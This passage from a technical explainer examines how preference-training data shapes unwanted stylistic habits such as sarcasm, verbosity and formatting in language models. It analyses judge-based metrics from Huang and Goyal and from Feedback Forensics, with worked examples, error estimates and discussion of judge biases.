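| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
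| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | A witty joke in place of advice | +3 | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection in place of an answer | −14 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The last row shows something nobody would have put on a list. Most of the people who labelled Community Alignment place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the sustainability advice mostly had nothing to do with the question. A model trained on these pairs might still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

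The features also depend on where the responses came from. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting different values, so its responses differ more in subject matter and less in style.

### Do the discovered features mean anything?

Movva and colleagues used AUC (also called AUROC), on which guessing scores 0.5, to test how well the features predict people's choices. The features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, and reward models fine-tuned on the same data averaged 0.766. The features therefore achieve about two-thirds of the reward models' improvement over guessing, but the share ranges from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, where most of what drives the labels is still unexplained.

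Some Community Alignment labellers wrote why they chose a response. In 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the features that predicted labels. The majority found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding the data.

None of this shows that a feature caused anyone's choice, but Movva and colleagues point out that such evidence isn't necessary, because a model can learn any feature that correlates with the label, whatever the reason.

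The method has limitations that matter for sarcasm. With only 32 features, a manner that appears in 1% of responses probably won't get its own feature. The autoencoder also works from the responses without the prompt, so the embedding may not record whether "What a brilliant plan" is sincere or sarcastic, which depends on the plan. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the results provide little evidence about sarcasm in factual replies like the Canberra one.

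The closest features they report are about joking. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from a sparse autoencoder's features. One of the ten features that best separated preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was described as "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". Its neighbours included one for untrue remarks, so the joking feature may have ranked highly because joking answers tend to be false, not because anyone disliked the humour.

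### Counting a feature once it has a name

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts but less suited to detecting known ones. Two of them also worked on *What's In My Human Feedback?*, so they have an interest in the claim about discovery. For the claim about detection, they cite other teams' tests. In one, on 113 classification tasks, a classifier using an autoencoder's features did no better than one using the language model's internal representations. In another, with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using the autoencoder. A likely reason is that the autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original representations.

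Movva and colleagues use a similar method. To compare datasets, they picked features that looked interesting and had a judge model decide, for 10,000 pairs per dataset, which response showed more of each feature. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF.

A developer who is worried about sarcasm can therefore skip the autoencoder and ask a judge model which response in each pair is more sarcastic. The sample must be large because most pairs won't differ. At the earlier rates of 6% and 2%, only about 16 of 200 pairs would differ. If the sarcastic response won 12 of those, the estimate would be 75% with a standard error of about 11 points. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 3 to 4 points, and there may be enough differing pairs to check whether the sarcastic response still wins when both are equally correct.

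## Measuring the share of unwanted features in the trained model's outputs

Checking the preference pairs shows which features a model could learn, but developers have to compare the trained model's responses with the reference model's to see which ones it did learn. Huang and Goyal did this partly by counting tokens, which detects sarcasm as poorly in the outputs as in the pairs. They also used a judge model to identify the main differences between the two models' responses, and calculated what proportion of those differences were desired.

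### The procedure

The measurement requires both models, a judge model and the lists of relevant and irrelevant features.

1. Pick 200 prompts at random from a set that the developers didn't use for training. Huang and Goyal trained on UltraFeedback prompts and took their test prompts from AlpacaEval.
2. Have the trained model and the reference model each write one response to every prompt.
3. Show the judge model a prompt and its two responses, labelled y1 and y2, without revealing which model wrote which. The judge in this case was GPT-4o-mini.
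4. Ask the judge to name the three most prominent features in which the responses differ, and to justify each choice.
5. For each feature where one response can sensibly be called better, ask which one it is. For the others, the judge answers "Not applicable".
6. Swap y1 and y2 and ask again.
7. Classify every label with the two lists and calculate the shares.

With 200 prompts, two orders and three features each time, this takes 400 calls to the judge and produces 1,200 labels. If $N$ is the number of labels, $R$ the number that name a relevant feature, and $D$ the number that name a relevant feature on which the trained model's response is better, then

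$$\text{relevant share} = 100\,\frac{R}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{desired share} = 100\,\frac{D}{N}$$

Every desired difference is also a relevant one, so adding the two shares would count the desired differences twice. In the pairs built from Llama 2's own responses, for example, the relevant share is 63.83% and the desired share is 41.83%. Splitting the labels into three groups that don't overlap is clearer: desired differences, differences in relevant features that aren't desired, and differences in irrelevant features. The second group is the relevant share minus the desired share, and the third is 100% minus the relevant share. The second and third groups together make up the noisy differences.

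The second group is mostly cases where the reference model's response was better. It can also include relevant features for which the judge answered "Not applicable", so it may count some features that didn't get worse.

The judge chooses from a mixed list of 32 relevant and irrelevant features and isn't told which are which. It can propose a new feature if none on the list explains the difference. Such proposals presumably count as "other", which is classed as irrelevant. The judge is also instructed to use the two features about code only for programming tasks.

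Step 6 deals with position bias by swapping the order of the responses. If the judge always preferred the first response, a difference in helpfulness would count as desired in one order and not in the other, so the bias would favour neither model overall. Swapping the order doesn't correct other kinds of mistakes. Huang and Goyal state in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025) that they recruited no human annotators, so all the labels come from GPT-4o-mini.

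The same procedure works on training data. Developers sample 200 preference pairs and treat each chosen response as the trained model's output and each rejected response as the reference model's. The desired share is then the fraction of differences between chosen and rejected responses that the model should learn.

### One prompt worked through

Suppose one prompt is "Can I refreeze chicken that thawed in the fridge?" The reference model answers, "Yes, it's safe to refreeze it. It may be a little drier." The trained model answers, "Yes, as long as you do it within a day or two. It may be a little drier when you cook it. And yes, the freezer does work twice."

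The judge might give these invented labels:

| Order | Feature named | Better response | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model's response first | helpfulness | trained model's | desired |
| | verbosity | reference model's | relevant, not desired |
| | sarcastic or not | not applicable | irrelevant |
| Reference model's response first | helpfulness | trained model's | desired |
| | sarcastic or not | not applicable | irrelevant |
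| | tone | not applicable | irrelevant |

Three of the six labels name relevant features, so the relevant share for this prompt is 50%. Two of those three are desired, so the desired share is 33%. The other relevant label accounts for 17%, and the three irrelevant labels account for 50%. To get the shares for the whole test, a developer adds up the labels from all 200 prompts and calculates the percentages in the same way.

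All three irrelevant labels come from the remark about the freezer, which the judge labeled as sarcasm twice and tone once. The remark probably contributed to the verbosity label too, since it makes the answer longer without adding information. This one snide sentence could therefore have caused four of the six labels, and the useful advice about timing could have caused the other two.

The sarcasm labels don't record which response was sarcastic. A developer could learn that from the written justifications, or by adding a question to the prompt about which response has more of each feature.

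### Results for the two Llama models

Huang and Goyal report the relevant and desired shares for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B after training on five kinds of dataset. The table splits their percentages into the three groups.

| Training pairs | Llama 2: desired | Llama 2: relevant, not desired | Llama 2: irrelevant | Llama 3.2: desired | Llama 3.2: relevant, not desired | Llama 3.2: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
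| The model's own responses | 29.81 | 23.94 | 46.25 | 37.50 | 22.58 | 39.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.53 | 24.41 | 46.06 | 37.58 | 21.42 | 41.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.19 | 24.81 | 46.00 | 35.58 | 25.42 | 39.00 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward-model labels | 28.66 | 24.65 | 46.69 | 34.17 | 26.16 | 39.67 |
| Gemma and Mistral, fixed labels | 18.83 | 33.39 | 47.78 | 23.33 | 36.84 | 39.83 |

The published percentages for Llama 3.2 all correspond to whole numbers of labels out of 1,200. Several of those for Llama 2 don't; for example, 29.81% of 1,200 is 357.7 labels. The Llama 2 percentages fit a total of 3,600 much better, so that comparison may have used three times as many labels.

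The irrelevant share varies little with the type of dataset, staying between 46% and 48% for Llama 2 and between 39% and 41% for Llama 3.2. The difference between the two models is larger, averaging almost 7 points.

The desired share depends mainly on whether the dataset has fixed labels. For both models, it falls by about 10 points or more when the stronger source's response is always the chosen one. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows of the table, because those datasets differ only in their labels. For Llama 2, fixed labels lowered the desired share by 9.83 points, raised the share of relevant but undesired differences by 8.74, and raised the irrelevant share by only 1.09. For Llama 3.2, the desired share fell by 10.84 points, while the other two rose by 10.68 and 0.16.

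Nearly all of the lost desired differences were therefore replaced by other differences in relevant features, such as helpfulness and correctness, where the trained model's response was no better or was worse. Assuming that one response was better in almost every relevant difference, the Llama 2 model trained on its own responses was better in 55% of them, compared with 36% for the one trained on fixed labels. For Llama 3.2, the figures were 62% and 39%. Two responses from the same unchanged model should each be better about half the time, so fixed labels seem to have made both models worse on the features that training was supposed to improve.

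### Why fixed labels didn't raise the irrelevant share

Style predicts fixed labels better than it predicts reward-model labels, so the fixed-label model should pick up more of it. Huang and Goyal's token counts suggest that it picked up formatting at least. Surprisingly, though, the judge named irrelevant differences about as often as it did for the other datasets.

Mislabelling may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The model may have learned to write less helpful or less accurate answers from the pairs in which the fixed labels overruled the reward model. But in the fixed-label pairs, 36.33% of the differences were desired and 26.17% were relevant but not desired, so the chosen response was usually the better one on relevant features. In the outputs of the models trained on those pairs, relevant but undesired differences outnumbered desired ones.

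Another possibility is that a change of style made the answers worse. After training on the fixed-label pairs, Llama 2's responses were 22% shorter on average. The judge is instructed to treat less verbosity as better, so some of this shortening should have counted as a desired difference. But if a shorter answer leaves out a step or a warning, the judge will probably prefer the reference model's response and give helpfulness or correctness as the reason. The label then names a relevant feature even though the cause was brevity learned from the data. The sarcastic answer about chicken could have the same problem if the joke replaced the advice about timing.

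The judge always names three differences, so a larger change in style doesn't necessarily produce more irrelevant labels. Suppose the reference and trained models' responses already differ in tone and structure on most prompts. If training also adds emojis, the judge may still describe the difference as "structure of presentation". The irrelevant share would then stay the same even though the style had changed more.

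The irrelevant share can stay constant while the amount of unwanted style grows, because it is only the proportion of the most noticeable differences that a judge classes as irrelevant. A developer therefore can't conclude from similar shares that all five datasets taught style to about the same degree.

The desired share has a similar limitation. A slightly more helpful response and a much more helpful one get the same label, so a small improvement and a large one can produce nearly the same share. For Llama 2, the desired share ranks the five datasets in the same order as AlpacaEval does, which is some evidence that it measures something real. But training on the model's own responses raised the length-controlled win rate by almost 10 points and gave a desired share of 29.81%, while training on the two-source dataset with reward-model labels raised the win rate by less than 2 points and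 gave a share of 28.66%.

### From the training pairs to the outputs

Huang and Goyal say that a model learns desired differences in proportion to their presence in the training set, and that the same generally holds for other kinds of difference. The percentages for irrelevant differences don't support such a close relationship. If the relationship were that close, developers could predict a model's unwanted habits from its training pairs.

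| Training pairs | In the pairs | In Llama 2's outputs | In Llama 3.2's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's own responses | 36.17 | 46.25 | – |
| Llama 3.2's own responses | 35.33 | – | 39.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.58 | 46.06 | 41.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.17 | 46.00 | 39.00 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward-model labels | 38.25 | 46.69 | 39.67 |
| Gemma and Mistral, fixed labels | 37.50 | 47.78 | 39.83 |

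When Llama 2 trained on its own responses, irrelevant features such as style made up 36.17% of the differences between the chosen and rejected responses, and 46.25% of the differences between the trained model's outputs and the reference model's. The share of desired differences, which concern quality, fell from 41.83% in the preference pairs to 29.81% in the outputs. The share of relevant but undesired differences was slightly higher in the outputs, at 23.94% compared with 22.00%.

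Training may have amplified the style, but the selection of examples and the change of prompts could also explain the result. Huang and Goyal selected these pairs for a large reward margin, but they didn't select the outputs that way. A model that has improved a little will often write an answer about as good as the reference model's, and the judge then has to fill its three places mostly with differences in style. The prompts also changed, from UltraFeedback to AlpacaEval, and some prompts leave more room for stylistic differences than others.

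The rest of the table fits these more mundane explanations reasonably well. Gemma's pairs had the highest irrelevant share, at 43.58%, but Llama 2's outputs after training on them had one of the lowest output shares, at 46.06%. Llama 3.2's outputs after training on the same pairs had an irrelevant share 2.58 points lower than the pairs themselves. Across the datasets, the share varied by about 8 points in the pairs but by only 2 in each model's outputs.

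For desired differences, the fixed-label pairs fit the claim in one respect, since they had the lowest desired share in both the data and the outputs. But the gaps between datasets were far from proportional. In the data, the desired share was 37.83% for Mistral's pairs and 36.33% for the fixed-label pairs, a gap of 1.5 points. In Llama 2's outputs, the gap between these two datasets was more than 10 points.

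The other datasets aren't in the right order either. The two-source pairs with reward-model labels had a higher desired share than Gemma's or Mistral's pairs, but the models trained on them had a lower share. Huang and Goyal noticed the higher share in the pairs and suggest that the datasets may differ only marginally in quality, since some of their responses come from the same sources. That is plausible, but if so, the measurement is of little use to a developer choosing among those datasets.

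### Comparing the two distributions

The shares group 32 features into two or three classes, so they could hide a closer match between particular features. If pairs that often differ in friendliness produce a model that often differs from its reference in friendliness, that would be better evidence that the model learned the feature from the data. Huang and Goyal tested this for Llama 2 trained on its own responses. They calculated how often the judge named each kind of difference in the pairs and in the outputs, and compared the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

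$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here $P_i$ could be the share of labels for difference $i$ in the pairs, and $Q_i$ the share in the outputs. The result is zero if the distributions are identical, has no upper limit in general, and can change if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped.

The divergence was 0.2109 for relevant features and 0.1284 for irrelevant ones. With natural logarithms, this means that a typical label drawn from $P$ is about $e^{0.2109}$, or 1.23, times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$ for relevant features, and about 1.14 times as likely for irrelevant ones. Huang and Goyal conclude that the distributions are similar and that the model picks up the more prominent differences in the training set more strongly.

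The distributions as a whole do look fairly close. But a small divergence is weak evidence about any rare feature, including sarcasm. Suppose sarcasm accounted for 2% of the irrelevant labels in the pairs and 10% in the outputs, with the other irrelevant features keeping the same proportions among themselves. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.98\log\frac{0.98}{0.90} + 0.02\log\frac{0.02}{0.10} \approx 0.051$$

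and the divergence in the other direction is about 0.084. Huang and Goyal don't state the direction or the base of the logarithm, but with base 2 the two values would be 0.074 and 0.122, and all four are below 0.1284. The share of labels that name sarcasm could therefore have risen fivefold without making the distributions less similar than the ones they report. Without a separate figure for sarcasm, there is no way to tell whether differences in it became more common.

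Each divergence also covers only one of the two lists, so it doesn't reflect the change in balance between them. Even a measure that combined the lists would change little, because the rise in irrelevant labels from 36.17% to 46.25% by itself produces a divergence of only about 0.02.

A comparison for the fixed-label dataset would also be a better test of whether a source's stylistic habits carry over to the trained model. In the case they chose, Llama 2 writes both the chosen and the rejected response, so neither side has a consistent style that the other lacks. Some of the similarity may also come from GPT-4o-mini's tendency to name certain features whenever it compares two responses, which would make almost any two sets of labels look alike.

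Huang and Goyal also made a second comparison that doesn't rely on GPT-4o-mini. They calculated how much each of ArmoRM's 19 scores changed between rejected and chosen responses, and then between the reference and trained models' responses. The scores for honesty, code complexity and instruction following changed most in both cases, and together they accounted for over half of the total change.

This supports the idea that the model learned what the pairs contained, but ArmoRM also chose those pairs. A model trained to produce responses that ArmoRM scores highly should improve on the scores that separated them. Code complexity also ranks near the top for general chat prompts, which is odd and suggests that the individual scores don't always measure what their names describe. The comparison covers only ArmoRM's features, so it doesn't measure tone or sarcasm.

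### Asking about one trait at a time

As with the training pairs, a developer can ask the judge about sarcasm directly. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for this. A judge model sees two responses and decides, for each trait on a list, whether the first shows more of it, the second shows more, both show it or neither does. The judge assesses every listed trait, not only the three most prominent, so even the fourth or tenth most prominent gets an answer on every prompt.

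The toolkit summarises the answers for a trait in a score called strength. Its first component is relevance, the proportion of prompts on which the judge picked one response rather than answering "both" or "neither". Its second is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad \text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of those picks that went to the model of interest, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. The toolkit shuffles the order of the responses, so Findeis and colleagues set $p_e$ to 0.5, and kappa becomes $2p_o - 1$. With that value, strength simplifies to

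$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{prompts where the trained model shows more} - \text{prompts where the reference model does}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

Suppose the trained model is more sarcastic on 24 of 200 prompts, the reference model is more sarcastic on 4, and the judge finds no difference on the other 172. Relevance is 28/200, or 0.14, and kappa is about 0.71. Strength is 0.10, which is also (24 − 4)/200. If training had reduced sarcasm by the same amount, strength would be −0.10.

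Huang and Goyal's procedure would give the same result whether sarcasm had gone up or down. If the judge named sarcasm in both orders on all 28 of those prompts, sarcasm would account for 56 of the 1,200 labels, or 4.7%. If other differences were more prominent on most of those prompts, the figure could be close to zero.

Findeis and colleagues used the toolkit to compare the public release of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that Chatbot Arena had evaluated at about the same time. They took existing responses from the experimental version, generated new ones from the public version with the same prompts, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The experimental version's strength was 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text, 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.95 for engaging with the user and 0.94 for personal pronouns. A strength of 0.95 for enthusiasm means that the experimental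 version was more enthusiastic than the public one on at least 95% of prompts.

In total, five traits differ on nearly every prompt. A judge that could name only three would have to omit at least two each time, and would probably never mention a moderate rise in sarcasm.

The wording of a trait also affects its score. The experimental version had a strength of 0.97 for being more verbose but only −0.75 for being more concise, although the two traits should be opposites. The judge may have answered "neither" more often when both responses were long. A developer could ask about both sarcasm and sincerity to see whether the answers agree.

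These results describe the difference between two finished models, so they don't show what preference fine-tuning contributed. The toolkit's comparison of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models over time has the same limitation, because it measures all of them against GPT-4o rather than against their own reference models.

Unlike the irrelevant and desired shares, strength can also be used to compare a single trait in the pairs and in the outputs on the same scale. For the pairs, the developer subtracts how often the rejected response shows more of the trait from how often the chosen one does. Findeis and colleagues did this for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by human experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's. If a developer then found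 that verbosity had a strength of, say, 0.60 in the trained model's outputs, it would have become more consistent than it was in the data.

### Measuring the amount

Strength measures how consistently one model shows more of a trait, but not how much more. A model that adds one bold phrase to every response and a model that adds 20 could both have a strength of 1. For features that are easy to count, developers can compare the amounts directly. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that Olmo 2 7B used bold formatting about 1.1 times per response before DPO and about 6.1 times after. The researchers also sent both versions 16 short greetings, such as "Hello" and "How are you?", and sampled five responses to each. The average reply grew from about 20 tokens to about 34.

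These counts are easier to interpret than a share, because a developer can judge whether six bold phrases are too many more easily than whether an irrelevant share of 46% is too high. The greetings also show why it helps to choose prompts where a habit would be out of place. A reply to "Hello" rarely needs 34 tokens, while extra length might be useful in an answer about tax law.

To measure sarcasm, a judge model can label each response as sarcastic or not, without seeing the other model's response. If it labels 3 of the reference model's 200 responses and 23 of the trained model's 200 as sarcastic, the rate has risen from 1.5% to 11.5%. The developer can then read all 26 responses in a few minutes to check whether the judge was right. They can also repeat the count on plain factual questions, where sarcasm is most likely to be unwanted.

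## Judging whether the measured share can be trusted

Huang and Goyal report their shares without margins of error or a baseline that compares the reference model with itself. Before drawing conclusions from the shares, a developer should rule out several causes that have little to do with what the model learned. Most of these checks reuse the same prompts and judge model, so they take little extra work.

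### When the share rises and the style stays the same

The irrelevant share of differences can rise even if the number of irrelevant differences stays the same, because the share also depends on how many other differences there are. Suppose a judge could list every difference between a trained model's responses and the reference model's on 200 prompts. For one trained model, it lists 400 desired differences, 100 relevant but undesired ones and 250 irrelevant ones, so the irrelevant share is 33%. Another model, trained on worse data, has only 150 desired differences but as many of the other two kinds. Its irrelevant share is 50%, although its style has changed no more than the first model's. A developer who saw only the two shares might spend weeks removing stylistic differences from the data, when the actual problem was that the second model had improved too little.

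The same thing happens when the judge gives only three labels, because when a desired difference disappears, another difference takes its place. Counting the feature itself reveals the problem. If the irrelevant share has risen but the trained model writes no more sarcastic remarks or bold phrases per response than before, the share rose because the rest of the total changed.

### Comparing the reference model with itself

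The judge has to name three differences even when two responses are nearly alike. To get a baseline for no training, a developer can sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model, label one "trained", and run the judge as usual. The sampling must include some randomness, or the two responses will be identical.

If training had no effect, each response should win about half of the relevant differences, so the desired share should be about half of the relevant share. For Llama 2 trained on its own responses, the relevant share was 53.75%, which gives an expected desired share of 26.9%. The measured share was 29.81%, only 2.9 points higher, so most of it would probably have appeared even without an effect from training. After training on the fixed-label pairs, the expected share is 26.1% and the measured share is 7.3 points lower. Relevant differences with no winner would reduce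 both expected shares somewhat.

There is no such shortcut for the irrelevant share, so the developer has to run the comparison. If two samples from the unchanged Llama 2 gave an irrelevant share of 46%, the 46.25% after training would be no evidence of a change in style, but if they gave 30%, the 46.25% would be strong evidence of one.

### Several labels for one change

Both lists contain overlapping labels. Tone, friendliness and politeness can all describe one change, and correcting one false date could count as an improvement in correctness, factuality and truthfulness. The shares therefore depend partly on how many near-synonyms each list contains.

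Findeis and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in their Feedback Forensics toolkit by checking how often a judge's answers for one trait matched its answers for another. An avoidant tone went with refusing to answer, as expected, but factual correctness went with structured formatting, verbosity, examples and confidence. Longer, better-structured answers may be more accurate, or the judge may be rating answers as correct because they are well structured and confident.

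To test whether overlap matters, a developer can merge the near-synonyms into groups, count each group at most once per comparison, and recalculate the shares. If the datasets then rank differently, the original ranking depended on the vocabulary. The developer should choose both the list and the groups before anyone looks at the outputs.

### Sampling error

For a share $p$ calculated from $n$ independent labels, the standard error is

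$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 pairs and three labels each, $n$ is 600, and a share of 30% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The difference between two such shares has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 2.6 points. Llama 2's desired share was 29.81% after training on its own responses and 28.66% after training on the two-source pairs with reward-model labels. That gap is less than half a standard error, too small to tell which dataset is better. The gap between 29.81% and the 18.83% after training on the fixed-label pairs is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

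Asking the judge again with the responses swapped doubles the number of labels, but they describe the same responses, so counting them as new evidence would overstate how much evidence there is. If the Llama 2 percentages do come from 3,600 labels covering 600 different pairs, the standard error of a difference would be about 1.5 points, and the 1.15-point gap would still be too small to distinguish from noise.

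The difference between the desired share and its baseline, half the relevant share, has a standard error of $\tfrac12\sqrt{r/n}$, where $r$ is the relevant share. For Llama 2 that is about 1.5 points. After training on its own responses, the desired share is 2.9 points above the baseline, or about two standard errors, which is borderline. After training on the fixed-label pairs, it is 7.3 points below, or nearly five standard errors. The harm from fixed labels is therefore much better established than the benefit from Llama 2's own responses, at least by this measure.

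All of these calculations treat the labels as independent, but labels from the same pair are correlated. A more correct response is usually more helpful too, so the judge's second label often repeats information from its first. If $\rho$ is the correlation between labels from the same pair and $m$ is the number of labels per pair, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With three labels and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, and the standard error of a difference rises from 2.6 to 3.3 points. If the three labels always agreed, there would in effect be only 200 independent labels, and the standard error would be 4.6 points. The fixed-label drop would still be 2.4 standard errors.

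Nobody has to guess the correlation, because resampling whole prompts takes account of it:

1. Keep all the labels for a prompt together, including both orders and every trained model under comparison.
2. Draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recalculate each share, and the difference between them, from the labels of the drawn prompts.
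4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling by prompt removes some noise from the comparison when two trained models answered the same prompts, since a prompt that tends to produce stylistic differences affects both shares. Findeis and colleagues resample this way when they compare two judge models, and they adjust for the number of traits they test. That adjustment matters here too, because among 32 features with no real change, one or two will usually look significant at the 5% level.

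A second training run on the same pairs could give a slightly different model. The only way to measure this variation is to train again, since resampling prompts doesn't capture it.

### Order and formatting

GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Huang and Goyal used, tends to favour whichever response comes second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries from the SummEval dataset changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict in 329 comparisons. It chose the second summary both times in 273 of them (83%). Swapping the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's in 142. *DIAL* (2026) reports that sensitivity to order also varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so these counts may not apply to chat responses.

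Running both orders stops the judge's position bias from favouring either model, but the bias still makes real differences look smaller. Suppose the trained model's response is better in 70% of comparisons, but in 30% of all comparisons the judge ignores the content and picks the second response. The trained model then wins 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%, or 64%, of comparisons. A developer can report how often the verdict changes with the order, and count those cases as ties.

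The comparison of the reference model with itself may be especially vulnerable to order bias. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes this bias as strongest when two responses are close in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost none when five judges compared identical responses. But those judges could declare a tie, which Huang and Goyal's judge can't do on features such as helpfulness.

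Formatting had a much larger effect in Soumik's tests. The judges compared pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. The bias score is the proportion of pairs in which a judge preferred the markdown minus the proportion in which it preferred the prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, against 73–97% for every judge except GPT-4o. The human sample is small, but the gap for the most biased judges is too wide to dismiss.

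A judge biased toward formatting could describe a formatted answer as more helpful or more coherent, which would count an unwanted habit toward the desired share. GPT-4o-mini wasn't among the five judges, and it may not share GPT-4o's near-neutrality. The direct test is to add bold text and bullet points to the reference model's responses without changing a word, then have the judge compare each formatted copy with the original. If the formatted copies win on helpfulness or correctness more than half the time, the judge is counting formatting as quality.

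### Can a judge recognise sarcasm?

People don't agree very well on sarcasm. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), which introduces a Yoruba dataset, lists earlier English studies in which annotators' agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.56 to 0.67. One study reached 0.81, but only on examples the annotators were confident about. In *Sarc7* (2025), four trained readers sorted sarcastic lines into seven types, and a fifth reader's agreement with their majority was 0.67. Deadpan and polite sarcasm were among the hardest types to label. A chatbot's sarcasm, including the remark about maps, would probably be of these two types.

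Results on how well language models detect sarcasm conflict. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), the 15 highest-ranked models each caught at least 94% of a set of difficult sarcastic posts. That figure is recall, which doesn't penalise a model for calling sincere posts sarcastic. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) tested GPT-4o on transcripts of dialogue, which omit the speaker's voice. GPT-4o's macro-F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, was 67.5%. On *CEI* (2026), a test of how well models interpret indirect remarks, seven models averaged 15.2% on sarcasm and irony, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Agreement between people on the same remarks was also low, with a kappa of 0.25.

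Evaluative language, like sarcasm, is hard to label. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) compared labels of evaluative language in TED talks, and neither people nor models got beyond moderate agreement with an expert. Both struggled with the same categories, so a model judge and a single human checker could agree with each other and both be wrong.

Judge errors affect a comparison in a predictable way. Let $s$ be the true rate of sarcasm, $h$ the proportion of sarcastic responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the proportion of sincere responses that it wrongly flags. Then

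$$\text{measured rate} = h\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

Suppose the judge catches 90% of sarcastic responses ($h = 0.9$) and wrongly flags 5% of the others ($f = 0.05$). If training raises the true rate of sarcasm from 2% to 10%, the measured rate rises from 6.7% to 13.5%. The measured rise of 6.8 points is close to the true rise of 8, because most of the false alarms cancel. But sarcasm appears to have doubled when it has increased fivefold. Once people have checked enough responses to estimate $h$ and $f$, the developer can solve the equation for $s$, the true rate.

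The false alarms cancel only if the judge makes them equally often for both models. If training made the answers shorter, and the judge mistakes curt answers for sarcastic ones, the measured rate could rise even if sarcasm did not. The human check therefore has to cover responses from both models.

### How reliable is Feedback Forensics?

Feedback Forensics doesn't limit the judge to three differences, and its strength score has a direction. But it still depends on a judge model, and Findeis and colleagues' own tests show roughly how much.

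Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses for ten traits, without seeing any judge's answers. For each trait, they decided whether it applied to the pair and, if so, which response showed more of it. The table gives average agreement over the ten traits, with each judge compared to the two researchers' combined labels.

| | Does the trait apply? | Which response shows more? |
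|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one vote | 80% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini, unanimous votes | 71% | 88% |

On average, the judges look nearly as good as people, but agreement on some traits is weak. The two people's kappa on whether a trait applied averaged 0.34, and for politeness it was 0.09, hardly better than chance. For factual correctness, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the people about which response was better only 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Correctness is one of Huang and Goyal's central relevant features, and GPT-4o-mini decided which response had more of it.

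A trait's strength depends partly on how many pairs the judge thinks the trait applies to, so a judge that detects humour in more pairs can give a higher score. Findeis and colleagues tested this by having two judges compare ten newer models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. For humour in GPT-5.3-Chat's responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a strength of 0.03 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 0.46. For politeness in Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, the judges gave 0.47 and −0.22, so their scores differed even in direction. But when both judges found a significant difference, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. Findeis and colleagues recommend confirming any difference between model families with a judge from another family.

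The larger findings hold under both judges. GPT-5-Chat used bold and italic text much more consistently than GPT-4o (a strength of 0.69 with Gemini as the judge), while GPT-5.1-Chat used it less (−0.50). The ChatGPT models also changed more between versions than the others. Averaged over all 40 traits, the widest gap between any two versions was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini.

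In the feedback data, Chatbot Arena users favoured structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). Politeness had a strength of about 0.15 in PRISM and MultiPref, but only 0.01 in Chatbot Arena. The list of traits doesn't include sarcasm, though it can be added. The nearest trait is humour, whose strength is close to zero in all three datasets. The win rates below come from the published kappas.

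| Dataset | Pairs that differ in humour | Funnier response chosen | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 5% | 69% | 0.02 |
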